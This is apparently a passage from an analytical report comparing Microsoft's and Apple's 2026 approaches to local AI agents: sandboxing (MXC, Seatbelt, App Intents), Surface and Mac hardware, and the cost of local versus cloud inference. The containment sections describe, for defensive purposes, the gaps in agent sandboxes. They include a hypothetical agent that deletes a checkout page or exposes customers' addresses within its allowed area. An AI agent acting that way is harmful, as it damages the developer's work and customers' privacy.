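Gas Town's *macOS sandbox-exec Research Report* (2026) found in March that sandbox-exec still worked without problems and that Claude Code and Codex both used it. The report predicted that the underlying mechanism, Seatbelt, would survive because Apple's own services depend on it. However, Apple could change Seatbelt to suit its own software without considering the needs of agent makers.

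In June 2025 Apple introduced container, an open-source tool that runs each Linux container in its own small virtual machine. A developer could use it to give an agent a Linux system that contains only the website's folder, with a stronger barrier than Seatbelt provides. But the agent could not build an iPhone or Mac app there, because Xcode does not run on Linux. Willison wondered whether container might replace sandbox-exec but thought it seemed to solve a different problem.

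Apple has done more to bring agents to the Mac than to confine them. In February 2026 it added Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents to Xcode. It does not appear to have released a general containment system for agents or a counterpart to Microsoft's planned agent identities. In October, Seatbelt was still the only mechanism MXC used on a Mac, which suggests that Microsoft's engineers had found no newer Apple mechanism that suited them better.

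### Siri and declared actions

Apple limits its own assistant in another way, through App Intents, a programming interface it introduced in 2022. Developers use it to declare which actions their apps make available to Siri and the Shortcuts app. An airline's app might declare one action for showing a booking and another for changing a seat, and specify the information each one needs. If the airline has not declared an action for cancelling a flight, Siri cannot cancel one through App Intents. The developer can also make the app ask for confirmation before it changes anything.

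This makes mistakes easier to contain, because the airline has decided in advance what the assistant can do in its app. It also limits Siri to what developers have prepared for it. A coding agent is useful largely because it can combine commands in ways its makers did not plan, so a short list of approved actions would remove much of its value.

In late 2025 Microsoft previewed something similar, called agent connectors, which let agents reach apps and tools through a registry on the PC. A Windows layer between the agent and the connector can request consent, keep a record and enforce containment. Apple and Microsoft are therefore closer on assistants than a comparison of MXC with Siri would suggest. They differ more on agents that run arbitrary commands. Microsoft has built a general tool for these agents, while Apple has mostly left their makers to use Seatbelt.

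### Microsoft's sandbox on Apple's computers

On a Mac, MXC translates the developer's policy into Seatbelt rules, which Apple's kernel enforces. Microsoft supplies the policy format and the translation software. Support for macOS was experimental in June, but by October Microsoft listed process containers for macOS alongside those for Windows 11 and Linux.

The Mac version is weaker at controlling network access. According to the programmer's notes, MXC on a Mac rejects rules that allow or block particular websites or network addresses, because Seatbelt has no suitable control for them. Microsoft's documentation suggests sending the traffic through a proxy, a separate program that can keep the list of permitted sites. Willison noted that Anthropic's sandbox software also uses Seatbelt but supports such lists. Microsoft could therefore probably close much of the gap without waiting for Apple.

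InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) said Microsoft's June announcement presented Windows as the trustworthy system for autonomous agents. Reuters later described the same security technology as part of a challenge to Apple. But developers who use Copilot on a MacBook can also use MXC, and Apple's kernel enforces its restrictions. Microsoft has good reason to allow this because it sells Copilot to Mac and Linux users as well as Windows users.

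The management controls in Microsoft's security announcement challenge Apple more than the rest of it does. Microsoft has announced Intune's MXC policies for Windows 11 only, and it describes the planned Entra and Agent 365 controls as features of Windows. A company that wants to set rules for every agent on every laptop may therefore prefer Windows once those features arrive. Someone who runs one agent at home has much less reason to switch to Windows.

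### Rules from an IT department and permission from a user

IT departments set MXC policies, while Apple's permission prompts leave the decision to the user. An IT department can consider a policy carefully and test it before applying it to everyone, but it does not know what each employee will ask an agent to do. Users know what they want done, but they have to answer a prompt in the middle of other work, usually without any way to see what the agent will do with the access.

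| | MXC policy on Windows | App permissions on macOS |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A developer or IT administrator | Mostly the user |
| When | Before the agent starts | When an app first asks |
| Access to files | Chosen folders, with reading and changing set separately | Whole protected folders, or files the user picks |
| Internet access | Can block everything or allow chosen destinations | On or off for apps in the App Sandbox; no general prompt for others |
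| Main weakness | Someone has to predict what the job needs | People approve requests without much thought |

This contrast has exceptions. Companies can use management software to set some Mac permissions in advance, and Copilot asks Windows users for permission before it reads their files. A developer who works alone on a Windows PC is both the administrator and the user, and may loosen an MXC policy as casually as a Mac owner clicks "Allow".

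For businesses, rules set in advance are probably the better starting point. An agent can take hundreds of actions in an hour, so an employee who had to approve each one would save little time. A fixed policy also gives every employee the same protection, including those who would have approved anything. But a policy that blocks legitimate work will soon lead to requests for exceptions, and if the IT department takes two days to answer them, employees will look for agents it doesn't manage.

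One programmer on Hacker News proposed a compromise in which the agent starts with very little access and the user can approve blocked requests later from a dashboard while the agent continues with other work. OpenShell supports part of this. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* divides its rules into those that are fixed once a sandbox exists, including file access, and those that people can change while the sandbox is running.

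### What containment cannot prevent

An agent can still do bad work within the area it is allowed to use. In Microsoft's website example, it could delete the checkout page or introduce a bug that shows one customer's address to another. MXC would allow both changes, as intended, because the agent has permission to change the website. The developer still has to review the changes and keep a copy of the old version. Apple's sandbox has the same limit, as does any system that controls access without checking the quality of the work.

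Containment also depends heavily on the policy. If a developer gets tired of failed builds and lets the agent change the whole work folder, the server configuration is no longer protected. A separate policy for each kind of job is safer, and Spcnet.it advises against reusing one permissive policy for development, testing and production. CodeReport Global recommends starting with no network access, keeping passwords and access keys for live systems out of the agent's reach, and giving it a disposable copy of the project so that its mistakes don't damage the original.

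MXC has an audit mode that helps developers write policies by recording which resources a trusted program uses and producing a draft policy from the record. It turns the sandbox off while it records, so Microsoft warns developers never to use it with untrusted code. Someone still has to edit the draft, since it covers only what the program did during that run. A build that downloads a new package once a month may work for weeks under the unedited draft and then fail.

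## The computers: Nvidia-based Surface machines and Apple's Macs

Most recent PCs and Macs can easily confine an agent, since even one of MXC's microVMs uses about 100 megabytes of memory. Microsoft's compressed coding model needs about 53 gigabytes, so anyone who wants to run it has to choose a computer carefully. The most expensive Surface machines can hold large models and process long prompts quickly. Apple's faster Macs should generate answers more quickly, and its laptops last much longer on battery power.

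### Specifications and prices

Microsoft sells the Surface Laptop Ultra with two versions of the N1X, the chip in Nvidia's RTX Spark computers. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review*, the $2,599 model has 18 processor cores, 24 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage. In *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review*, for the technology site Gizmodo, Barr (2026) tested the most expensive version, which has 20 cores, 128 GB of memory and 1 terabyte (TB) of storage. It costs $3,300 more, which pays for a better chip and twice the storage as well as the extra memory.

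Apple changed its MacBook Pro range after Microsoft's event. On 27 October it put its newest chip, the M6, into the cheapest 14-inch model, which starts at $1,999 (Apple, 2026; Voorhees, 2026). The next day it announced a more expensive version with a touch display and either the M5 Pro or M5 Max chip (Apple, *MacBook Pro with PROLED XDR Display*). These chips are older than the M6 but better suited to large AI models because they support more memory and move data faster.

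The table gives US prices. The Surface machines' bandwidth is estimated from Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small 2025 desktop with a closely related chip and 128 GB of memory. The 24 GB laptop may have lower bandwidth. The Dev Box's memory is also inferred, from its price, which is only $100 more than the 128 GB laptop's.

| Computer | Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Laptop Ultra | RTX Spark (N1X) | 24 to 128 GB | About 273 GB/s | $2,599 with 24 GB; $5,899 with 128 GB |
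| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | RTX Spark | Probably 128 GB | About 273 GB/s | $5,999 |
| MacBook Pro, 14-inch | M6 | Up to 32 GB | Up to 170 GB/s | From $1,999 |
| MacBook Pro with touch display | M5 Pro | Up to 64 GB | 307 GB/s | From $2,899 |
| MacBook Pro with touch display | M5 Max | Up to 128 GB | Up to 614 GB/s | Depends on memory and storage |
| Mac mini | M6; M5 Pro also available | 16 to 32 GB with M6 | Up to 170 GB/s with M6 | From $899 |
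| Mac Studio | M5 Max | 36 to 128 GB | 460 or 614 GB/s | $2,499 with 36 GB |
| Mac Studio | M5 Ultra | 96 to 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $5,499 with 96 GB |

The desktop figures come from Apple's *Mac Studio* specifications and its Mac mini announcement (Apple, 2026). The laptop chip figures come from *MacBook Pro*, a buyer's guide by MacRumors, a site that covers Apple. MacRumors also lists the Mac Studio's starting prices.

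Prices are hard to compare at exactly the same memory size. In March AppleInsider priced a 16-inch MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory at $7,349, which is $1,450 more than the top Surface laptop. But that Mac had 8 TB of storage, eight times as much as the Surface, and an optional anti-glare screen, so the difference is a poor measure of what Apple charges for memory. Apple also sold that model before it introduced the touch display.

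Among the desktops, a Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra costs $500 less than the Dev Box. It has 96 GB of memory, while the Dev Box probably has 128 GB, but it moves data more than four times as fast. The Mac is the better choice for a model that fits in 96 GB, unless the buyer needs Windows or Nvidia's software. The Dev Box makes more sense for models that need the extra 32 GB.

A shortage of memory chips has pushed up some of these prices. Thurrott's *Apple's Mac Studio is Being Refreshed* reported in August that the shortage had recently led Apple to raise the price of the cheapest Mac Studio to $2,499. MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Chip and 512GB of RAM* (2026) said Apple had stopped selling the previous 512 GB model in March for the same reason. Apple planned to offer 512 GB again in late October, and MacRumors expected that model to cost well over $10,000.

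### Why memory size decides which models fit

All of a model's parameters normally have to fit in memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by the eight bits in a byte. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 35 GB.

The operating system, other programs and the KV cache (the running store of text) also need room. A reasonable rule is to leave a quarter of the memory for them. On Macs with plenty of memory, macOS similarly limits the graphics processor to about three quarters of the total by default. At 4 bits per parameter, the rule allows 1.5 billion parameters for each gigabyte of memory.

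By this rule, the cheapest Surface Laptop Ultra can hold a model with about 36 billion parameters. It could run Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Aion 1.0 Plan, but not the coding model that Microsoft demonstrated, which is 53 GB, more than twice the laptop's total memory. An M6 Mac mini with 32 GB can hold about 48 billion parameters, but it can't run the coding model either. Both computers are useful for running small models or an agent that relies on a model in the cloud.

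Microsoft advertises the Surface Laptop Ultra as able to run compressed models with 280 billion parameters, but a 128 GB machine can hold only about 192 billion at 4 bits each. At 4 bits, 280 billion parameters take up 140 GB, more than all the laptop's memory. They fit in 128 GB only at fewer than about 3.7 bits each, and even then leave no room for Windows or the conversation.

If Windows, the agent and the KV cache need 20 GB, the model has 108 GB left, or about 3.1 bits per parameter. Microsoft compressed its own coding model to roughly that level and its score on SWE-Bench Verified fell by only 1.8 percentage points, so the claim is believable. But Microsoft's engineers had worked out which parts of that model tolerate coarse rounding. A developer who compresses another company's model to 3 bits with standard software may see a larger drop.

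The 20 GB could also be too little for a long session, because some models need far more room for the KV cache than others. The developer might have to reduce the context length, as El Bruno did on a machine with separate graphics cards. A 128 GB Mac has the same problem with a 280-billion-parameter model. A Mac Studio with 256 GB could hold such a model at 4 bits and have 116 GB left.

### Why bandwidth limits the speed of writing

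To write a token, the computer reads from memory every parameter that the model uses for that token. It does the arithmetic, adds the token to the text and then reads the parameters again for the next one. However fast its processor is, the computer cannot write tokens faster than its memory can deliver the parameters:

**maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters read for each token**

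The simplest case is a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. If it has 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each, the computer has to read 35 GB per token. A Surface with a bandwidth of 273 GB per second can therefore generate at most about 7.8 tokens per second (273 ÷ 35), while a MacBook Pro with the fastest M5 Max can generate up to 17.5. For an agent to write 10,000 tokens of code, the Surface would need at least 21 minutes and the Mac at least nine and a half.

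The speed limit is much higher for a mixture-of-experts model. Microsoft's coding model takes up 53 GB but uses only about 5 billion of its 138 billion parameters for each token. At the same average compression, those 5 billion take up about 1.9 GB. The limit on the Surface is therefore around 140 tokens per second, compared with about 5 if the model were dense and had to read all 53 GB for each token.

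Vijayan measured 51 tokens per second on an RTX Spark PC, ten times as fast as a dense model of that size could run but well under half the theoretical limit. The test's 120,000-token input probably explains part of the shortfall, because the computer also has to read the KV cache for every token it writes. Compressed models also tend to keep more bits than average in their most heavily used parts, which adds to what the computer reads.

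The table shows the same calculation for four machines. The last column is for a model of the same size and design as Microsoft's coding model, which Microsoft has offered for local use only on Windows. "Tight" means the model would leave less than a quarter of the memory free.

| Machine | Bandwidth | Limit, dense 70-billion model at 4 bits | Limit, model like Microsoft's (53 GB, 1.9 GB read per token) |
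|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Laptop Ultra, 128 GB | About 273 GB/s | 8 tokens per second | 140 tokens per second |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Pro, 64 GB | 307 GB/s | 9 | 160 (tight) |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max, 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 18 | 320 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 96 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 34 | 630 |

None of these machines would reach its limit in practice, but the ratios between the limits are a fair guide to their relative speeds when generating text. Soni and Rooprai reported in June that Nvidia's chip could make Windows PCs competitive with Macs on memory bandwidth. If DGX Spark is a good guide to the Surface, that is roughly true for Macs with an M5 Pro, but the M5 Max has more than twice the Surface's bandwidth. Even the $2,499 Mac Studio, at 460 GB per second, should generate text faster than the $5,899 Surface if the model fits in the Mac's 36 GB of memory.

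### Reading the prompt

A language model has to write tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. The whole prompt already exists, so the computer can process hundreds or thousands of its tokens together, reading each parameter from memory once and using it for all of them. The chip's arithmetic speed then usually limits how fast the computer can process the prompt.

Each parameter in use requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. For a model that uses 5 billion parameters at a time, processing a 128,000-token prompt takes at least 1.3 quadrillion operations. The total is much higher because the model also compares each token with the ones before it, and that work grows quickly as the prompt gets longer.

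Apple's figures show how far the two speeds can diverge. Citing its own tests in the program LM Studio, Apple (2026) advertised the M5 Ultra as processing prompts up to four times as fast as its predecessor, the M3 Ultra, though memory bandwidth rose by only 50 percent. Apple had added circuits to the graphics processor for the kind of multiplication that AI models use, which speed up reading a long document far more than writing a long reply. Apple's tests of the new M6 Mac mini show a similar jump, with prompt processing up to 4.8 times as fast as on the M4 model.

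For a coding agent, reading can take longer than writing. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tokens of code and writes 2,000 tokens of changes. At the roughly 770 tokens per second that Microsoft measured for its local coding model, reading takes a little over two minutes. Writing takes about 40 seconds at Vijayan's speed. The KV cache preserves the work already done, so the agent doesn't have to reread everything at every step, but each new file adds to the wait.

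Microsoft's comparison, in which the Surface produced its first token 2.1 times as fast as a MacBook Pro, therefore mainly tested reading speed. Ifanr reported no comparison of writing speed, where the bandwidth figures suggest the Mac's M5 Pro would be slightly ahead. Generating images and video, for which Microsoft also gave figures, favours raw computing power too, because the computer works on a whole picture at once instead of one token after another.

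Microsoft also tested against the M5 Pro, the weaker of Apple's two chips for large models. The M5 Max has up to 40 graphics cores, twice as many as the M5 Pro. If prompt processing speeds up in proportion to the number of cores, an M5 Max would take about as long as the Surface to produce the first token, then generate text about twice as fast. It would also cost more than an M5 Pro, so the comparison is fairer for someone with a fixed budget than for someone who wants the fastest laptop.

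### What reviewers found

Ostrum had named the MacBook Pro as the Surface team's target, and most reviewers judged the laptop against it. The first reviews appeared on 16 October, and the rest followed in November. All the reviewers tested a machine that people could buy, so their results are better evidence than Microsoft's launch figures.

Reviewers liked the laptop best for local AI. Tom's Guide's *I broke up with my MacBook Pro for Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra* credited it with "superior local AI performance" and listed its large memory as another benefit. TechRadar, which was much less enthusiastic overall, also counted local AI as a strength. Neither verdict means the Surface is faster than every Mac at every AI task. Barr found that even the 128 GB version with the best chip fell short of an M5 Max MacBook Pro in processor and raw graphics performance.

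Nvidia also has a software advantage that speed tests can miss, because developers write much AI software first for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. For example, a researcher can often run a new image model on an Nvidia machine straight away but may have to wait for someone to adapt it for the Mac. This matters less for popular language models, which programs such as LM Studio run on both kinds of computer.

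Hellard (2026), in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI*, a review for the business technology site IT Pro, praised the laptop's performance on work spread across many cores but criticized its single-core speed. Developers should benefit because compiling a large program can use all 20 cores, but many everyday jobs, such as loading a complicated web page, depend mostly on one. Hellard doubted that office workers would strain the machine much, and added that a MacBook Pro would be wasted on them too.

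Tom's Guide likewise found that processor performance trailed Apple's, as Siegler had predicted.

Reviewers disagreed more about the battery. Barr wrote that it could last a working day and that the laptop performed well when unplugged. Hellard called battery life mediocre, and TechRadar described it as "drastically shorter" than a MacBook Pro's. All three could be right if the Surface lasts a working day and the MacBook Pro lasts much longer. Apple claims up to 24 hours for both of its new MacBook Pro models, but that is a best case, and running a large AI model continuously would drain either company's laptop much sooner.

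The Surface also has a software problem that Macs mostly no longer have. RTX Spark uses the Arm processor design, but developers wrote most older Windows software for the x86 design used by Intel and AMD. Windows can translate x86 programs as they run, but this takes time. Barr found that some demanding apps, especially games, loaded more slowly than on an x86 PC, and not only the first time. The review also mentioned software bugs.

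Apple started moving the Mac to Arm in 2020, and developers have since rewritten most popular Mac apps. Apple has announced that it will withdraw most of its own translation software after macOS 27, the current version. Microsoft cannot easily do the same, because many companies depend on old Windows programs that nobody will rewrite. The problem is fairly small for a developer who mainly uses Copilot, a browser and a code editor, all of which have Arm versions.

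Apple's new touch-display MacBook Pros also changed the weight comparison after the first reviews. Barr had found the 4.5-pound Surface slightly lighter than a 16-inch MacBook Pro. Apple then described the new models as "3- and 4-pound designs", which would make even the larger one lighter than the Surface. The reviews' speed findings still apply because Apple kept the M5 Pro and M5 Max chips.

TechRadar considered the new 14-inch Mac, at $2,899, better value than the $2,599 Surface because it has twice the storage and a better screen. That is sensible for most buyers at that price, because the $2,599 Surface has too little memory to run the large AI models that are its main attraction.

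The overall verdicts differed more in tone than in substance. Bowden (2026), in *I've lived with Microsoft's $6,000 Surface Laptop Ultra*, considered the laptop very close to the best alternative to a MacBook Pro. Hardawar, in a single headline, called it the most powerful Surface yet and placed it behind Apple. Barr preferred it to any other laptop tested that year, but could not recommend paying nearly $6,000 just to run an agent such as OpenClaw. Tom's Guide thought a contest with Apple was the wrong way to look at it, because Nvidia had traded some efficiency for memory, gaming and AI.

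### Linking four Mac Studios

The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, they take up 500 GB, so a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory has almost none left for macOS or the conversation. One machine could hold such a model at 3 bits per parameter, in about 375 GB. To use more bits or get answers faster, a company can link several Macs, as Apple did when it ran a trillion-parameter model on four of them in September.

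Apple connects the Macs with Thunderbolt 5 cables and describes the result as "a vast shared memory pool", which is a little misleading. A Thunderbolt 5 connection carries up to 120 gigabits (15 gigabytes) per second, one eightieth of the speed at which an M5 Ultra reads its own memory. The system would be extremely slow if one Mac had to fetch parameters from another for every token.

The software avoids this by dividing the model so that each Mac keeps its own share of the parameters. One common method works as follows:

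1. The software splits every layer of the model into four parts and loads one part into each Mac.
2. For each new token, all four Macs read their own parts of the first layer at the same time and do the arithmetic.
3. The Macs exchange their results, which are tiny compared with the parameters, and combine them.
4. They do the same for each of the remaining layers, and then start again with the next token.

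The Macs may have to exchange results more than a hundred times to produce one token, so even a short delay in each exchange adds up. RDMA reduces that delay because the data bypasses the usual networking software on each machine.

Apple reports that four linked Mac Studios generate answers up to three times as fast as one. Four machines have four times the bandwidth of one, so even in Apple's best case, about a quarter of the possible gain is lost to exchanging data between the machines and other overheads. That is still a good result for computers joined by ordinary cables.

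A trillion-parameter model could be quite usable on such a system, judging by its estimated writing speed. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the system would have to read 16 GB per token. One M5 Ultra could write at most 75 tokens per second if it could hold the whole model, and four could write at most about 225 if Apple's threefold gain applied. Actual speeds would be lower, especially in long sessions.

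Running all four machines from one power socket was effective showmanship. Apple rates each Mac Studio at a maximum of 480 watts, so four could draw up to 1,920 watts, more than the 1,800 watts an ordinary American 15-amp socket can supply. The machines must have been drawing less than their maximum or using a stronger circuit. Either way, a company would not need a server room to run them, but four Macs with 512 GB each would cost well over $40,000 by MacRumors' estimate.

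### Windows on DGX Station

Microsoft's only option for models of this size is the planned Windows version of DGX Station, which uses the same kind of chips that Nvidia sells for data centres. It has roughly 750 GB of memory, enough for a trillion parameters at 4 bits, but the memory is split into two parts. About 250 GB belongs to the graphics processor and runs at around 7,000 GB per second. The remaining 500 GB or so belongs to the main processor and runs at about 400 GB per second, slower than the memory in an M5 Max.

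A model that fits in the faster part of a DGX Station's memory should run much more quickly there than on any Mac. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits is twice that size, so about half its parameters have to stay in the slower memory. If Kimi K2 drew equally on both halves, the station would spend at least 20 milliseconds per token reading from the slower memory, which would limit it to about 50 tokens per second. Four linked Macs might well answer a single user faster. Software can speed up the station by putting the most heavily used experts in the faster memory.

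DGX Station makes more sense for a team. When several agents work at once, the computer can read a parameter once and use it for all of them, much as it does with the tokens of a prompt. Each agent then adds more arithmetic than memory traffic, and Nvidia's data-centre chip can do far more arithmetic than a Mac. A company might therefore share one station among the 32 or more agents that ifanr mentioned. With a mixture of experts, this saves less memory traffic because different agents often need different experts.

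A company can start with one Mac Studio and add more as its needs grow, or give the machines back to individual employees when a project ends. It has to buy a DGX Station all at once, but then has only one computer to maintain. Its programmers can also test software on the same kind of Nvidia chip they later rent in a data centre.

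## Who pays for local AI, and who can sell it to businesses

A company that buys a DGX Station or four Mac Studios pays for its AI up front, which Microsoft and Apple both present as an advantage. "There's no cost per token," Apple's Johny Srouji said in September, according to MacDailyNews. Microsoft calls this "unmetered intelligence", and in November Vijayan applied the idea to "increasingly demanding coding workloads" on RTX Spark PCs.

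The claim is nearly true, since a computer uses very little electricity per token. A fixed cost also makes budgeting easier. An agent stuck in a loop overnight can run up a large cloud bill, but on a local machine it wastes a few cents of power. Whether the machine saves money overall depends on what the same tokens would have cost in the cloud.

### Why Microsoft would move work out of its own data centres

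Microsoft's bet on moving work from Azure to its customers' PCs, as Reuters described it, is slightly strange because the company makes a great deal of money renting out Azure.

The most likely explanation is that Microsoft is short of capacity. Amy Hood, its finance chief, said customers still wanted more than the company could supply, according to *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a report on Microsoft's results by the Chinese financial site 格隆汇. Engineers had freed some computing power by running the equipment more efficiently, and Microsoft gave it to Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Prices for tokens from high-quality models were also higher than Microsoft had expected.

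Moving routine work onto PCs would free server capacity in much the same way. If laptops handle simple coding jobs that bring in a few cents each, Microsoft can use the servers for customers who pay more for a stronger model.

This motive may not last. Yicai's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026) reports that Microsoft added 24 data centres in the quarter, spent $45.2 billion on equipment and buildings, and expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter. If supply catches up with demand, Microsoft will lose a sale when a job runs on a customer's laptop instead of in its data centres.

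Microsoft is also expanding usage-based billing, which local AI is supposed to avoid. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of Copilot customers using pay-as-you-go credits grew by more than 75 percent in the quarter. Credit use by GitHub's agent features more than doubled. Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing by default from 1 December for the Copilot licence it sells to smaller businesses. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, and resellers can set it to zero.

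Customers therefore have a reason to watch where Microsoft sends their work. Satya Nadella said that 90 percent of Copilot queries used its automatic mode, in which software picks the AI model. As Microsoft extends automatic choice to the PC, it will choose between a cloud model that earns it money per token and a local model that doesn't. Nothing suggests that it favours the cloud for this reason, and it currently has too little cloud capacity to want to. But a company that buys expensive laptops to reduce its bills should check whether those bills fall.

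Apple has less of a conflict than Microsoft because other companies lose the revenue when a business replaces cloud tokens with a Mac Studio. The table compares the two companies' latest quarterly results, using Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, Apple (2026) and the breakdown of Apple's sales in Evans (2026), *Apple Q4 financials*.

| | Microsoft, quarter to 30 September 2026 | Apple, quarter to 26 September 2026 |
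|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $92.3 billion, up 19% | $114.5 billion, up 12% |
| Main source | Agents and Infra, which includes Azure and Microsoft 365 for businesses: $76.8 billion | Products: $82.9 billion, of which iPhone $57.6 billion |
| Cloud computing for rent | Azure: $33.2 billion, up 48% | No comparable business |
| Computers | Windows licences and devices: down 22% | Mac: $10.8 billion, up 24% |

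For Apple, AI servers are mostly an expense. Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, reported that the cloud costs of Siri AI will affect Apple's profit margin, so Apple saves money whenever an iPhone answers a question by itself. But Apple can also earn some money from cloud AI, because subscribers to iCloud+, its paid storage plan, get more daily use of the Apple Intelligence features that run on its servers. This income is tiny beside Azure's, but it gives Apple some reason to make those features worth paying for.

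### How many tokens pay for a bigger laptop

The Surface Laptop Ultra with 128 GB of memory costs $3,300 more than the 24 GB version. A developer could run MAI-Code-1.1-Flash locally on the 128 GB laptop or use it through the cloud on the 24 GB one. The local and cloud versions of the model scored almost the same on coding tests, so they are close substitutes for routine work.

ModelCompare's *AI Model Intelligence*, a list of model prices, gives the cloud version's price as $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens of code and writes 2,000 tokens of changes would cost 2 cents for reading and about a quarter of a cent for writing, an average of about 22 cents per million tokens.

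At the speeds Microsoft measured, the laptop would take just under three minutes to do the same job. Assuming it draws 100 watts and electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power would cost less than a tenth of a cent, or about 0.8 cents per million tokens.

**tokens needed to break even = extra price of the machine ÷ (cloud price per token − electricity cost per token)**

$3,300 ÷ ($0.22 − $0.008) is about 15,600 million tokens, or 15.6 billion. The developer would have to run the job roughly 153,000 times.

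Cloud bills can be higher than this because an agent calls the model many times during a job and resends the earlier text each time. Providers usually charge a reduced rate for text the model has already processed. CloudPrice's *microsoft mai code 1 flash* puts that rate at a tenth of the normal reading price for the model's predecessor. If the newer model has the same discount, resending an average of 50,000 tokens in each of 20 calls adds 2 cents to the job, which nearly doubles its cost. A local machine keeps the processed text in its own memory, so there is no charge for reusing it.

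The table shows how long the laptop takes to recover the $3,300. Light use means 20 jobs a day and full use means eight hours of continuous work, both for 250 days a year. The last column assumes the laptop runs nonstop.

| Cloud price avoided | Jobs to break even | Light use | Full use | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current price ($0.20 read, $1.20 written) | 153,000 | 31 years | 3.6 years | 10 months |
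| Current price, plus 2 cents a job for resent text | 79,000 | 16 years | 1.9 years | 5 months |
| Predecessor's price ($0.75 read, $4.50 written) | 40,000 | 8 years | 11 months | 11 weeks |
| Ten times the current price (hypothetical) | 15,000 | 3 years | 4 months | 4 weeks |

A developer who gives an agent 20 jobs a day will replace the laptop long before it pays for itself. Someone who keeps the agent busy all day might recover the money in two to four years, which is about as long as many companies keep a laptop. The savings are convincing only for agents that run day and night, and a desktop suits that work better than a laptop.

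Microsoft made its own sales argument much weaker in August, when GitHub listed MAI-Code-1.1-Flash at 73 percent less than its predecessor. Microsoft AI attributed the cut to more efficient training and serving. At the old price, the laptop would have paid for itself almost four times as fast. Data centre operators can charge so little partly because each server handles many people's requests at once.

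The last row of the table represents a much stronger cloud model. Compared with that model, the laptop looks like a bargain only for jobs that the smaller local model can do equally well. A developer who needs the stronger model for difficult bugs will still have to pay for it.

The $3,300 also buys a faster chip and more storage, so a developer who would pay half of it for those upgrades alone would break even in half the time. But people with annual Copilot subscriptions may save nothing. GitHub counts each request to this model as a quarter of one "premium request", and subscribers who stay within their allowance pay nothing extra.

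The sums are similar for Macs. By the prices in Chen (2026), *Cook's parting shot*, the cheapest Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra costs $3,000 more than the cheapest Mac Studio. If the owner runs an open-weight model with a similar cloud price, the Mac needs about a tenth fewer jobs than the Surface to break even. It also generates text faster, so a busy owner could finish those jobs sooner.

### The Signal65 report

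Microsoft commissioned *Unmetered Intelligence*, a report on this subject that the research firm Signal65 published in September. Ryan Shrout, the firm's president, wrote it. Microsoft reviewed the text for factual accuracy and terminology, but Signal65 says Microsoft did not influence the findings.

Signal65 defined six capabilities that it thinks an operating system for agents needs, such as running AI locally and controlling what agents do. It then compared Microsoft's June announcements with each one, without measuring anything. It concluded that Windows was "delivering against all six", although it listed agent containment as still in preview. Signal65 offers the framework as a way to judge any operating system, but applied it only to Windows.

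The central chart shows the cost of cloud-only AI climbing as agents do more, while the cost of combining local and cloud AI stays much flatter. The curves represent Microsoft's argument rather than measured costs. Signal65 labels them "illustrative" and promises to replace them with measurements from its own hardware tests.

The numbers in the report come from other companies. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that businesses' spending on access to AI models rose from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, found that average monthly spending on AI rose from about $63,000 to $85,500 in a year. Both figures support Signal65's point that total bills can grow while the price of each token falls, because agents use many more tokens. But both were nearly a year old or older by September 2026, and neither measures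 what a company saves by buying PCs.

Signal65 claims that dividing work between local and cloud models can make it five to ten times cheaper. In its report's list of highlights, it credits this saving to routing. In the body, it credits routing combined with caching (reusing text the model has already processed) and batching (handling many requests together). Cloud providers can cache and batch without involving a PC. A company can also route easy work to a cheap cloud model such as MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and keep much of the saving.

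Signal65 also leaves out the price of the hardware when it calculates value. It gives price ranges for the machines, from about $800 for an ordinary PC to $50,000 or more at the top, but counts the benefit as "tokens and cost avoided". This omission matters because, in the Surface example, each job saves money but the laptop still takes decades to pay for itself under light use.

The report is more persuasive about data. Signal65 draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that people selling information may have to reveal it before anyone will buy. It argues that with cloud AI the buyer has to reveal information instead, because a company must give the model its private knowledge to get good answers, and its employees' corrections teach the system still more. Keeping that work on the company's own machines could be worth paying for even if it saves no money. But a contract that forbids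 the provider to train on the data addresses part of this worry and usually costs much less than new computers.

### Windows has the customers

Microsoft starts with a large advantage in offices. Linn Huang of the research firm IDC put Windows at 91.3 percent of business desktops and laptops and Apple at about 4.6 percent, in figures MacDailyNews took from Reuters. Most companies already have staff who manage Windows and suppliers who sell it. Millward says Microsoft has about 500,000 partner firms.

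Microsoft can also add local AI to contracts that customers already have. Its E7 licence combines Copilot with security products and Agent 365, which tracks agents. Hood said that companies were paying for millions of E7 seats. Apple offers IT departments nothing similar, so a business that wants Macs for AI usually has to find the agent and the management software elsewhere.

The 91.3 percent figure overstates Microsoft's lead in local AI because it counts every office PC, including millions with far too little memory for a large model. Choosing a machine for agents is also a different decision from replacing staff laptops. CIO Dive quoted an analyst who calls such a machine an "infrastructure PC" and expects companies to pay for it from the budget that covers servers and cloud services. The people who control that budget will compare a Mac Studio with a cloud contract, and may care little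 about which computers other employees use.

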